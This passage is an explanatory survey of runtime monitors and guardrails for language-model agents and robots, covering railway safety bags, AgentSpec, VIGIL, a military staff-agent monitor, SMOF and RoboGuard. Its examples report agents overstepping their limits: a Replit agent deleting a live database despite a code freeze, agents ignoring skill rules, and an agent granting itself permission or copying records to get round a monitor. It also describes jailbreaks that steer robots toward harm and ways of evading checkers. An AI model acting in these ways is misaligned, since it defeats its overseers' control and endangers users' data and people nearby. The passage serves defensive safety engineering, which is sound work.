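An example from He and colleagues shows such a gap. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation that did not qualify, so an agent without a guardrail upgraded it to business class, which did qualify, and then cancelled it. They describe this as a workaround that the policy does not permit, and note that Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had checked for flown flights. But after that check, their formulas about cancelling and changing reservations would still allow the workaround if the agent charged the upgrade to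 a card in the customer's profile and looked up the reservation again, so that it showed business class.

Developers will probably notice a rule that is too strict, because it makes the agent fail ordinary tasks, but a rule that is too weak causes no visible trouble until somebody exploits it. Developers therefore need tests in which the system should block the agent, and the people who write these tests should work from the policy without looking at the formulas. A test in which Anna asks for Ben's profile would have exposed the missing condition.

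## A separate checker between the agent and its actions

In the Soteria tests, the violations stopped only when a monitor could refuse a tool call, regardless of the language model's plan. In the 1980s, railway engineers built a component with the same job, called a safety bag, a small, independent checker that must approve each command from a larger system before it takes effect. The safety bag must recognise commands that could cause a crash, but it doesn't have to be able to run a railway well. Rushby's example of aircraft loading divided the work in the same way, with a second program that could test a plan's balance without any skill in loading, but a safety bag does its checking while the trains are running.

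### The railway interlocking ELEKTRA

A railway interlocking is equipment that prevents dangerous combinations of signals and points (the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another). Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, report that Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking called ELEKTRA in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989. Its software has two channels, which the engineers built differently so that the same design mistake would be unlikely to appear in both. ELEKTRA also runs in triplicate so that it can keep working if a computer breaks down, but this does not protect against a programming error, because all three copies would make the same mistake at the same time.

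One channel does the interlocking's ordinary work, and the other is the safety bag. Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) describe a prototype of the safety bag in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*. It was a production system, a program made of if-then rules, and they planned about 100 to 200 rules, which they called safety assertions.

This example uses an invented station and rules to show how the two channels might handle one request. A signaller asks for a route from signal A, over points 4, to platform 2.

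1. The main channel works out that points 4 must lie to the left and proposes to move them.
2. The safety bag has a rule against moving points while a train is on them. The track detectors show no train there, so it approves the command and the points move.
3. The main channel proposes to turn signal A green. For this, the safety bag requires that the points on the route are locked in position, that every section of track is clear, and that no other active route crosses this one.
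4. Two carriages are still standing at platform 2. Because of a programming error, the main channel deleted the whole train from its records when the locomotive left. The safety bag reads the detectors, finds the platform occupied and refuses. Signal A stays red.

Refusal is safe on a railway because a red signal stops the train. Some fields have no such safe state. In cancer treatment, for example, a checker that blocks a dose of cisplatin leaves the tumour untreated.

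The benefit of a second channel depends on how independent it is of the main one. Suppose the main channel proposes a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and the safety bag misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If they fail independently, a dangerous command gets through about once in 10 million hours, or 1,100 years. But if both teams worked from the same incorrect track plan, the safety bag would approve the commands that the main channel gets wrong.

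The checker must also answer in time. Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988), in *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, complained that most AI languages could not handle time-critical problems efficiently. They developed a faster rule language, PAMELA, which Alcatel was using for an expert system with hundreds of rules for monitoring railway stations. In PAMELA, an urgent rule can interrupt another rule halfway through, for instance when a train enters a section unexpectedly. The interrupted rule may then refer to a fact that has changed, so the programmer has to test for this. Speed was only part of the difficulty, because response times were also unpredictable. Barachini (1994), in *Frontiers in Run-Time Prediction for the Production-System Paradigm*, still named this as a major obstacle to using expert systems in real-time control.

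ELEKTRA came into wider use, and Kantz and Koza counted about 15 installations by 1995. According to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002), Alcatel delivered one with 188 points for the marshalling yard at Wels and called it the largest in operation in Austria. A later product page, Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, describes ELEKTRA as having two different software channels and a rating of SIL 4, the highest of four safety levels, which allows less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for equipment in continuous use. The long service is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how many dangerous commands the safety bag stopped, or how many harmless ones.

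Other engineers have borrowed the idea. *Software Safety Supervision On-board Autonomous Spacecraft* describes a safety bag for spacecraft, and *Validation of Safety Necessities for a Safety-Bag Component in Experimental Autonomous Vehicles* (Brini, Crubille and colleagues, 2018) studies one for experimental cars.

### What makes the design work

Every command has to pass through the checker. If a maintenance panel can also turn signal A green, the safety bag does not protect against mistakes made at that panel.

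The checker also needs its own information. In the example, it read the track detectors itself. If it had relied on the main channel's list of trains, it would have approved the green signal.

The checker also has to be simple enough for people to verify. Engineers can check 200 assertions one by one, but they could not do the same for software that plans all the traffic of a large station.

Computer security has a similar concept, the reference monitor. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trusted component that nobody can bypass and that stops any operation that would break a policy. The paper cites a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider that a monitor that can only watch and halt can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite moment. It could enforce "No green signal while the platform is occupied", but not "Every train eventually reaches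 its platform", because halting operations can't make a train arrive.

*Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, by Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, describes KAoS, a system that enforced policies on software agents from outside in the early 2000s, well before language models. One example policy forbids members of a group to send unencrypted messages outside the group. Agents need not consent to a policy or even be aware of it, and wherever possible KAoS blocks a harmful action beforehand instead of penalizing it afterwards. The paper contrasts this with Weld and Etzioni's planner, in which the agent itself takes account of the safety conditions. KAoS policies still apply to an agent that is full of bugs or was written to do damage.

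### Why telling the agent is not enough

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database anyway. The freeze was only a text instruction to the language model, and the agent still had access to the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company was separating development databases from live ones. This separation prevents the agent from accessing live data while it works on code, even if it ignores instructions.

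Li and colleagues found similar failures in "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that companies distribute to their customers to teach agents a type of task. One skill from the data company Databricks requires the agent to stop immediately if a certain program is missing or out of date. In a test run, the agent carried on after the version check failed to confirm a suitable version. A Microsoft skill forbids overwriting an existing file of notes for agents, but an agent overwrote it. In 216 test runs, VIGIL, a monitor that Li and colleagues built, raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations.

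In some of the 34, the agent was not at fault. For example, an NVIDIA skill set no limit on resubmitting failed jobs, so an agent kept sending them to expensive processors. A checker that enforced only the skill's own text would have allowed this. VIGIL caught such violations only because people could also give it general rules that applied across several skills.

### AgentSpec: a rule in three parts

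Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for rules that a program enforces on an agent. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it; a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions; and one or more enforcement actions. An invented rule for a case like Lemkin's might look like this:

```
rule @protect_live_data
trigger RunDatabaseCommand
check
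    is_live_database
    removes_data
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Suppose an agent is clearing out old test records and proposes a command that deletes the whole customer table. AgentSpec intercepts the command before it runs. The trigger matches, so AgentSpec evaluates the predicates, which are short Python functions. The first checks the database's address and finds that it is the live database. The second finds the word "DELETE" in the command. Since both are true, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user whether to run the command. If the user says no, the run ends. If the agent had been connected to a test copy, the first predicate would have been false and the command would have run without AgentSpec asking the user.

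Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a preset action such as making a backup, or have the language model review its own plan again. The last option is the weakest because it returns the decision to the model that the rule was supposed to check.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three fields. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and the agent tried to run 422 programs. Their rules flagged 333 of these. In two categories, the programs did not contain the fault that the instructions had asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. They flagged only 3 of 25 programs that leak secrets indirectly, for instance through how long a calculation takes. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

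Without rules, the simulated household robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving tests, six rules kept a simulated car within the law in all eight scenarios.

These are good results for dangers that somebody has already described, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the detailed risk descriptions that came with the tests. Evaluating the predicates took only 2.8 milliseconds in code runs that averaged 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds in robot runs that averaged 10 seconds. When a rule requires asking a person, the delay also includes the time that person takes to answer.

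### VIGIL: judging the whole history

AgentSpec decides when a particular action comes up. Some violations are hard to see at that point because the problem is something that did not happen earlier. Li and colleagues give an example from software for self-driving cars. An agent processes dashcam video to find moving objects, and one rule says that it must validate certain intermediate results before using them. In one recorded run, the important steps were these:

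| Step | What the agent did | Data involved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Estimated how the camera itself was moving | Produced the estimate M |
| 5 | Used the estimate to line up two video frames | Used M |
| Later | Checked the format of the finished result | Checked the result, not M |

Each step is normal, and the final check passed. But nobody had validated M, so the car's planner could have received a map with a pedestrian marked as background.

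VIGIL first turns the agent's tool calls into a list of facts, such as "step 5 used M" and "step 3 came before step 5". The rule becomes a formula over these facts:

- For every step e that uses a value x, there is an earlier step that validated the same x.

For step 5, the formula requires an earlier step that validated M. VIGIL passes the facts and the formula to Z3, the satisfiability checker that Agent-C also uses. Z3 finds that they cannot all be true and returns a smallest set of conditions that clash with the facts. Here that set contains only the condition on step 5, so VIGIL blocks the step and can report why. The format check makes no difference because it came too late and concerned a different value.

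This reasoning assumes that the list of facts is complete. If the list contains no validation of M, VIGIL concludes that none took place.

Other rules forbid an action altogether, require it after some event, or forbid it from one event until another. VIGIL can block an action that is forbidden or comes too early. When a rule requires an action that the agent may still take later, VIGIL checks for it only at the end of the run, when it can report the failure but no longer prevent it.

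A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafts the formulas from the skill's written instructions and may use only the names of actions and data that occur in the run. Once the formulas are drafted, ordinary software makes every decision.

For the main test, Li and colleagues collected 152 recorded runs and labelled 72 as violations and 80 as harmless. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted tool calls, and with Claude Opus 4.6 acting as a judge of the whole record:

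| System | Violations detected (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage depends on the type of violation. On two public collections where a single action is usually enough to reveal the violation, it barely beat the best alternatives, with F1 scores of 94.2% and 96.3% against 94.1% and 96.0%. A developer whose rules all concern single actions would gain little from the extra machinery.

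VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average, with 4.1 seconds spent translating the rules and 0.27 seconds checking them. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for reuse. This should save time, but an agent that starts using a new tool might need a new translation because the formulas refer to the actions in the run.

### A monitor for military staff agents

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that help military staff with planning. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, they argue that the rules in this work concern where something is, what happened before, and what a text means, all at once.

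Their main example is an agent that organises the evacuation of casualties. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function. The agent makes four calls:

1. It requests the protective marking for a flight.
2. It plans a route across the front line.
3. It amends the cargo list. The field for the type of load still reads "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition.
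4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

The violation occurs at the fourth call. To catch it, a monitor has to detect that the aircraft is crossing the line, keep a record that the aircraft still has the marking, and process the free text. Kekatos and colleagues use a separate monitor for each of these tasks, named spatial, temporal and semantic.

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The system acts on the worst verdict from the three monitors. The "presumably" verdicts are for judgements that rest on guesswork, such as whether a sentence describes ammunition. Some rules have a guard, a condition that switches the rule on. Here the guard is that the aircraft has crossed the line. Without this guard, the system would have to treat crossing as a violation in itself and would refuse lawful medical flights.

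The spatial monitor also covers data. It uses a network in which some points are places, with distances in kilometres, and others are computers. A connection between two computers has length 0 if they belong to organisations with the same access rights and 1 if those rights differ. Before each call takes effect, the system tests it on a copy of the network. If an agent proposes to open a data link to a partner organisation, the monitor can detect that the link would put a casualty's medical record within reach of people who aren't allowed to see it, and refuse the link before the record moves.

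Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless sequences for medical evacuation, and a matching set for supply convoys. The results were the same in both:

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three | 78% | 0% |
| Two of the three | 33–56% | 0% |
| All three, refusing definite violations only | 11% | 0% |
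| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0% | 0% |

None of the nine attacks succeeded, but with so few, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still reaches 30%. The researchers therefore generated 400 random variations for each field. The full system missed no attack and refused no harmless sequence, which lowers the upper limits to about 2%. However, the researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, and the variations belong to the same seven families, so these figures do not cover new kinds of attack. The check took about 5 microseconds per call, far less than VIGIL, partly because people wrote the rules beforehand and the semantic monitor only looks for words on a fixed list.

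Other tests of the monitor used agents that could react to a refusal. One agent used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and was given planted instructions meant to mislead it. It reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. A larger test used a simple planning program that had to send a casualty's record to a hospital and had no information about the rules. It broke the rules in 77% of 400 runs without the monitor and in none with it. Successful deliveries fell from 100% to 85% with the monitor. In every failed delivery, no permitted hospital was within reach, so the monitor was right to let the delivery fail.

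### Ways around the checker

Kekatos and colleagues also attacked their own monitor, and two of their attacks worked. Their system checked the location of a medical record when an agent sent it somewhere, but not when an agent used other tools to copy a record, create a new one or write a summary of one. An agent that was blocked from sending a record to a forbidden computer could therefore copy it there.

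The researchers had found each of the three gaps by a separate accident. They then routed all the tools through the check and added a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with every tool that can place one, and requires a refusal each time. This is a sensible habit for any developer, because a new tool can open a gap even if the rules haven't changed.

Scripts create a gap that is harder to close. In one run that VIGIL missed, the agent started a script that packed a file into an archive and deleted the original. The policy required checking the archive before deleting the original. The packing and deletion both happened inside the script, so VIGIL's list of facts contained only the call that started it. Li and colleagues propose recording more of what happens in the agent's working environment. A stricter option is to forbid scripts that the checker cannot analyse, but coding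 agents write scripts all the time.

### Harmless steps that add up

The dashcam and the medical flight both show how permitted actions can combine into a violation. To measure how much this matters, Kekatos and colleagues built a simple checker in the style of AgentSpec that had no memory. It let 67% of the attacks through. It also refused 33% of the harmless sequences, because it could not detect that somebody had already authorised the release of a record.

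Both systems remedy this by keeping a history. Another remedy is to verify the whole plan beforehand, as Soteria does. A history helps only if the checker can also tell which object each step concerned, because knowing that the agent validated something is of little use if the rule is about a specific object. When Li and colleagues removed the part of VIGIL that extracts file names and other details from commands, the share of violations it detected fell from 96% to 64%.

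### Conditions that call for judgement

A program can easily check whether a database address is on a list, but checking whether a command removes data is harder. The predicate in the invented rule looks for the word "DELETE", so it would miss a command that overwrites every customer's name with a blank. Conditions like "contains sensitive information" are harder still, and developers are tempted to have another language model judge them.

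That makes the checker fallible in much the same way as the agent. In the VIGIL tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had the complete record and still missed a third of the violations. A checker may also read the same planted instructions that misled the agent. When a language model writes the predicate beforehand, people can inspect it, but it may be too narrow. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for AgentSpec that caught 87% of risky programs, but some of its rules for protecting important system files covered only the files in the examples it had seen.

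The four verdicts are one way to limit the damage. A guess can produce a presumed violation, and the developer decides whether that leads to a refusal or a question to a person. In the tests on staff agents, refusing presumed violations stopped the last attack without blocking any harmless sequence. That result probably overstates how well the method works, because the semantic monitor matched words. A cargo list that reads "no ammunition on board" could trigger it, while an attacker could avoid it by writing "rounds for the rifles" if "rounds" is not on its word list.

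### False facts

A checker can apply a correct rule and still make the wrong decision if its facts are wrong. In the other successful attack on the staff-agent monitor, the agent needed permission to release a record and used one of its own tools to grant itself that permission, which satisfied the rule. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who issued each permission and ignoring any that the agent had issued. Even without this fix, the spatial monitor would have refused the release because the destination was forbidden, but a release to a permitted destination would have gone through.

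The same weakness affects simpler rules. If `is_live_database` relies on a label the agent can edit, the agent can relabel the live database "test" and delete it. As in ELEKTRA, the checker should get its facts from a source the agent cannot change, such as the hosting company's register of databases.

Designers must also decide how the monitor treats missing facts. In the staff-agent system, a condition about a record's location is false if the record has no location, so a record that does not exist yet cannot break a rule. This is reasonable for new records, but the monitor also finds nothing wrong with an existing record whose location nobody has entered.

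### Blocking too much

Progent flagged 47 of the 80 harmless runs in the VIGIL tests because its lists of permitted calls left out many safe commands. Rules that language models write can be just as restrictive. When vaguely instructed to avoid pouring liquids with unsafe results, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Its rule for cars made the vehicle stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the rule that people wrote adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. VIGIL once blocked an agent from moving a single appointment because the translation of a rule about bulk calendar changes left out the word "bulk".

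Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements, and AutoSpec addresses the same problem by learning exceptions from labelled runs. Tests with harmless cases are also necessary. Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless sequences by hand, but these did not reveal that their monitor looked up permissions under two different names. They found the fault through random variations, when the monitor blocked all 33 harmless cases in which somebody had given permission before opening a data link.

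A refusal disrupts the task less if the agent can act on it. The planning program in the hospital test received the reason for each refusal. If the destination was forbidden, it tried another hospital, and if a permission was missing, it requested one. In 80% of the runs with a refusal, it then delivered the record legally, usually with two extra tool calls. The small language model did less well. Even in runs without planted instructions, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 of its calls per run, though only one of the 12 unmonitored runs of that kind had ended in a violation.

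## Keeping a robot safe while it moves

A monitor can spend four seconds checking a database command, because the command has no effect until the monitor approves it. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers four metres in that time. A robot's monitor therefore has to intervene early enough for the robot to stop, using sensors that are sometimes wrong.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

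A robot continues at full speed during the reaction time, while its computer processes the sensor readings and the brakes engage. Then it slows down. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², this gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. Some other illustrative cases:

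| Case | Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1 m/s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s² | 0.7 m |
| Double speed | 2 m/s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s² | 2.4 m |
| Slippery floor | 1 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.5 m/s² | 1.2 m |
| Slow computer | 1 m/s | 2 s | 1 m/s² | 2.5 m |
| Very slow movement | 0.1 m/s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s² | 0.025 m |

In the basic case the robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers another 1.7 metres in that time. The robot must therefore start reacting when the person is 2.4 metres away, or 2.5 metres if its sensor can overestimate distances by 10 centimetres. A safety margin is an allowance like this between the point where the monitor intervenes and the point where harm becomes possible.

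Stopping a robot can make things worse, whereas stopping a train makes it safe. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) cites research showing that most accidents between people and robots involve the robot crushing someone against an object. If a safety monitor then cuts the power, the person stays trapped. A helicopter can't just stop either, so one group of engineers gave theirs precomputed emergency flight paths. Another option is to try a gentle stop through the robot's ordinary controller first, then use a separate hard brake if that fails, since the controller itself may be faulty.

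### SMOF, a method for choosing interventions

The French laboratory LAAS-CNRS developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) to help engineers decide when a monitor should intervene and how. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers usually specify such rules ad hoc, and existing monitors have few interventions, such as cutting the power for good. SMOF produces rules for an independent monitor that can also intervene temporarily. It has six steps:

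1. **Hazard analysis:** A team applies HAZOP guide words to diagrams of the robot's missions.
2. **Invariants:** The team turns each hazard that the monitor can prevent into an invariant, a condition that must always hold. It may refer only to things that the monitor can observe, such as speed.
3. **States:** A state is catastrophic if it breaks the invariant. It is a warning state if the robot could go from there to a catastrophic state in one step, and otherwise it is safe.
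4. **Interventions:** The team lists what the monitor can do, what effect each intervention has, and when that effect is guaranteed.
5. **Synthesis:** A program tries out ways of assigning interventions to the warning states. It tests them with NuSMV, a model checker, which is a tool that examines every sequence of states a model allows.
6. **Consistency:** The team combines the rules for all the invariants and checks that they never demand incompatible interventions, such as braking and accelerating at once.

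The synthesis program searches for rules that are both safe and permissive. Safe rules make every catastrophic state unreachable. Permissive rules must, by default, let the robot get from any non-catastrophic state to any other. Without this requirement, the program would accept a monitor that kept the brakes on forever.

### Working through one invariant

One of the robots was a Kuka machine for carrying objects around a factory that it shares with workers. It has a wheeled platform and an arm. The hazard analysis produced 13 invariants, and the monitor could handle seven of them. One of the seven was that the arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform is moving too fast.

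Suppose the speed limit is 1 m/s. If the platform can accelerate at 1 m/s² and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to work, it can gain another 0.2 m/s before they take effect. The monitor must therefore react at 0.8 m/s. With these invented numbers, the model has six states:

| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 m/s | Safe | Safe |
| From 0.8 to just under 1 m/s | Warning | Warning |
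| 1 m/s or more | Warning | Catastrophic |

The middle state with a folded arm counts as a warning because the robot could speed up and extend its arm in the same step.

At first, the monitor can only brake. Braking is guaranteed to work only if the speed has just reached 0.8 m/s, since a robot already at 0.99 m/s may pass the limit before the brakes respond. If the monitor brakes every time the speed reaches 0.8 m/s, the robot never enters the catastrophic state. But it also never reaches 1 m/s with its arm folded, which would be harmless. This violates the permissiveness requirement, so SMOF finds no solution.

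Masson describes how the engineers then added a second intervention, which keeps a folded arm from extending. With both available, SMOF finds exactly one solution:

- If the arm is extended and the speed reaches 0.8 m/s, brake.
- If the arm is folded and the speed is 0.8 m/s or more, keep it folded.

The robot can now drive fast with its arm folded, but it has to slow down before it reaches for anything. The second rule also makes the first one reliable, because without it the robot could extend its arm while driving at 0.99 m/s, when it would be too late to brake.

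Adding an intervention can be expensive, because the monitor needs an arm lock that works every time. Masson therefore extended SMOF so that engineers can specify which functions the robot needs, instead of requiring every harmless state to be reachable. If the robot never needs to exceed 1 m/s in the factory, braking alone is enough.

### When no permissive solution exists

Masson also applied SMOF to a robot from the French company Sterela that measures the brightness of airport runway lights. The robot works at night, and its operator supervises it from the end of the runway but can't see it. The team examined 1,623 deviations and found 97 with harmful effects, which they grouped into ten hazards. The monitor could deal with four of these hazards. Most of the others required operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will check.

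One invariant was that the robot must not enter a prohibited zone, and the monitor could enforce it only by stopping the robot completely. Once the robot stops near the boundary it cannot leave, so states far from the zone become unreachable and SMOF finds no permissive solution. The team relaxed the requirement so that each state only had to be reachable from the start of the mission. The monitor can then stop the robot, but somebody has to walk out and move it, which seems acceptable if it happens rarely.

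To measure a lamp, the robot has to hold its sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above it, so a monitor that stopped for every nearby object would make measurement impossible. Relaxing the requirement would not have worked for collisions, so the team added a laser sensor to distinguish low objects from tall ones. The monitor now stops the robot for tall objects and, for low ones such as lamps, keeps it from steering any closer.

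SMOF generated safety rules for a simple model with one obstacle and 16 warning states. A more realistic model with several obstacles had 94 warning states, which was too many for the synthesis program. The team wrote the rules for that model by hand and used NuSMV to verify that they were safe and permissive. This proof assumes that low objects never move, which is true of lamps but not of animals on the runway, such as hares.

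SMOF could not find a safe solution for another invariant on the Kuka robot, which was that the robot must not tilt an open box so far that parts fall out. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop a tilted gripper from picking up a box. The team considered either allowing tilting in the storage area, where parts would not fall far, or letting the monitor lock the gripper whenever the arm was tilted. The lock is safer because it keeps the original invariant.

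Sometimes there is no room for a margin. A gripper that snaps open, for instance, may have no intermediate position in which a monitor could react. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*, which uses a robotic walking frame as its example, explains when a margin exists and proposes an alternative for cases without one.

LAAS-CNRS lists a third industrial robot, a Kuhn machine that feeds livestock. The published results for the Kuka and Sterela robots are about their designs. They are therefore good evidence that engineers can use SMOF on real machines, but they don't measure how many accidents it prevents.

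### Software fences or richer knowledge

A monitor that keeps a robot 2.4 metres away from everyone also prevents it from helping an old man out of his chair. Some roboticists call such limits "software fences" and consider them a little too cautious. They argue that robots in factories and homes will need to touch people, and that to do this well a robot has to reason about the task, the person and what the person intends. They propose adding terms for humans, physical contact and safe movements to the robot's planning language, and have demonstrated this on a real robot with arms.

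In an invented example, a plan for helping the man stand up might include these statements:

- The man has asked for help and is holding out his left hand.
- Contact between the gripper and his hand is part of the task.
- Contact with any other part of his body is unexpected, so the robot should stop pushing and move back slowly.
- If he lets go while he is still rising, the robot should keep its arm still so that he can grab it again.

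A distance limit cannot distinguish these cases. The last one also shows how richer knowledge can prevent harm from an automatic retreat.

However, every statement in this plan depends on a judgement that could be wrong. The robot may mistake a wave for a request, or the man's sleeve for his hand. A fence needs only a distance and a speed, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Masson describes the same trade-off for monitors, where a sophisticated analysis can anticipate danger sooner and choose better responses, but a simple one suits the last barrier before an accident better.

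Simple limits can allow contact. The robot in the stopping-distance table needs only 2.5 centimetres to stop at 0.1 m/s, so a monitor could let it come close to people as long as it moves slowly and limits the force of its arm. The planner would use its richer knowledge to decide when to touch someone, and the monitor would enforce the speed and force limits even when that decision was wrong. This seems the best compromise, although a slow robot holding a knife can still hurt someone.

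### When the robot does not see the person

In 2016 a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler, causing a minor injury. According to Masson, the child had fallen over and the robot failed to detect him.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that traditional monitors often assume the robot's perception is correct. This is reasonable when the monitor uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest object. But a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian and only slows a little for a moving vehicle has to tell the two apart. A laser doesn't provide enough information for that, so the car needs a camera and a neural network, a program that has learned from examples. No simple formula connects the camera's pixels to the rule "do not hit a pedestrian".

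Ferreira and colleagues divide the dangers during operation into several kinds, which call for different responses:

| What goes wrong | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The network makes a mistake on familiar data | It misses a pedestrian in ordinary daylight | Detect the error from other evidence |
| The object belongs to no category the network has learned | A dog crosses the road, but the network has no category for dogs | Treat the object as unknown and don't rely on getting a better label |
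| The image is degraded | Fog, darkness or a faulty camera | Clean up the image or use another sensor |
| A familiar object looks unusual | An overturned truck, or people in winter clothes after training in summer | Look for features that stay the same, such as faces |
| Somebody attacks the system | Black lines painted on the road look like a lane | Use defences designed for such attacks |

The network's confidence is a poor guide to whether its predictions are right, because neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. Many researchers have instead built monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions, because the network may label an unusual image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. For example, a monitor that stops a delivery robot whenever it snows may score well at detecting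 unusual images, but the stops are unnecessary if the robot can still see everyone.

Some monitors are part of the network, while others are separate and examine its input, internal activity or output. A separate monitor might detect that a person the robot was tracking has vanished from one video frame to the next, which is implausible. It could then slow the robot until the person reappears or another sensor confirms that the way is clear.

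Robots can become much less safe when their camera images are degraded. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports on tests by Robocurve in which robots exceeded the accepted level of risk 27% of the time, and 88% of the time when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images. A safety test with clean images may therefore greatly underestimate the danger when a robot's lens is dirty.

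### RoboGuard: turning general rules into specific ones

SMOF's rules cover hazards that engineers identified for one robot and its tasks. A robot directed by a language model can receive almost any request, in places its designers never saw. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) enforced constraints on such robots using linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". But people usually have to list the specific constraints for such systems themselves.

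Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, introduced RoboGuard to produce the specific constraints automatically. Its designer supplies a description of the robot and a few general rules. In the tests there were three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. An invented example shows how RoboGuard applies the rule about harm:

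1. The robot's map contains three regions of a warehouse and the routes between them. Its camera detects a person in region 3, and the robot adds the person to the map.
2. A language model examines the map and reasons through each rule in turn. It concludes that driving into region 3 could injure the person, and writes the formula "always not goto(region 3)".
3. A second language model, which plans the robot's actions, proposes "goto(region 2), goto(region 3)" because a user has tricked it into ramming the person.
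4. An ordinary program converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of permitted and forbidden states, and follows the plan through it step by step. The second step breaks the formula, so the program rejects the plan and makes the robot follow the safety formula instead.

The language model that writes the formulas never receives the user's messages, so the user cannot argue with it directly. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the program's output always satisfies the formulas, but, as with Soteria, the formulas may be wrong. Some test failures occurred because RoboGuard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

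The researchers tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto somebody. They wrote ten versions of each and tried them in three types of simulated environment. The robot's planner used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The table shows how often the harmful plan went ahead:

| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
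|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a template designed to mislead | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Request refined by RoboPAIR, an automatic attack program | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. In a further trial on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR's attacks succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. Ravichandran and colleagues explain that the real scenes were easier than the hardest simulated ones.

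When the researchers had the language model write formulas without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also made the model's output more random, the rate reached 25.7%.

RoboGuard depends on an accurate map. In one run, a user told the real robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. RoboGuard wrote a rule against approaching the person only after the robot had detected them. If the camera had missed the person, as the security robot missed the toddler, RoboGuard would not have written the rule.

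Ravichandran and colleagues also acknowledge that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable when the robot's dynamics are critical to safety. The formula above forbids a destination but does not limit speed or braking. A variant called signal temporal logic can express distances and measure how close the robot comes to breaking a rule. If the robot must stay 0.7 metres from people, a distance of 0.9 metres scores +0.2 and a distance of 0.5 metres scores −0.2. A monitor could slow the robot when the score falls, before the robot breaks the rule.

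### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has tried to improve the language model's own judgement with a robot constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that guides the model when it decides what the robot should do. Google DeepMind's system generates these rules from real-world data and then amends them to add nuance. For example, it might change "never pick up a knife" to "never pick up a knife unless the task is preparing food and nobody is within reach".

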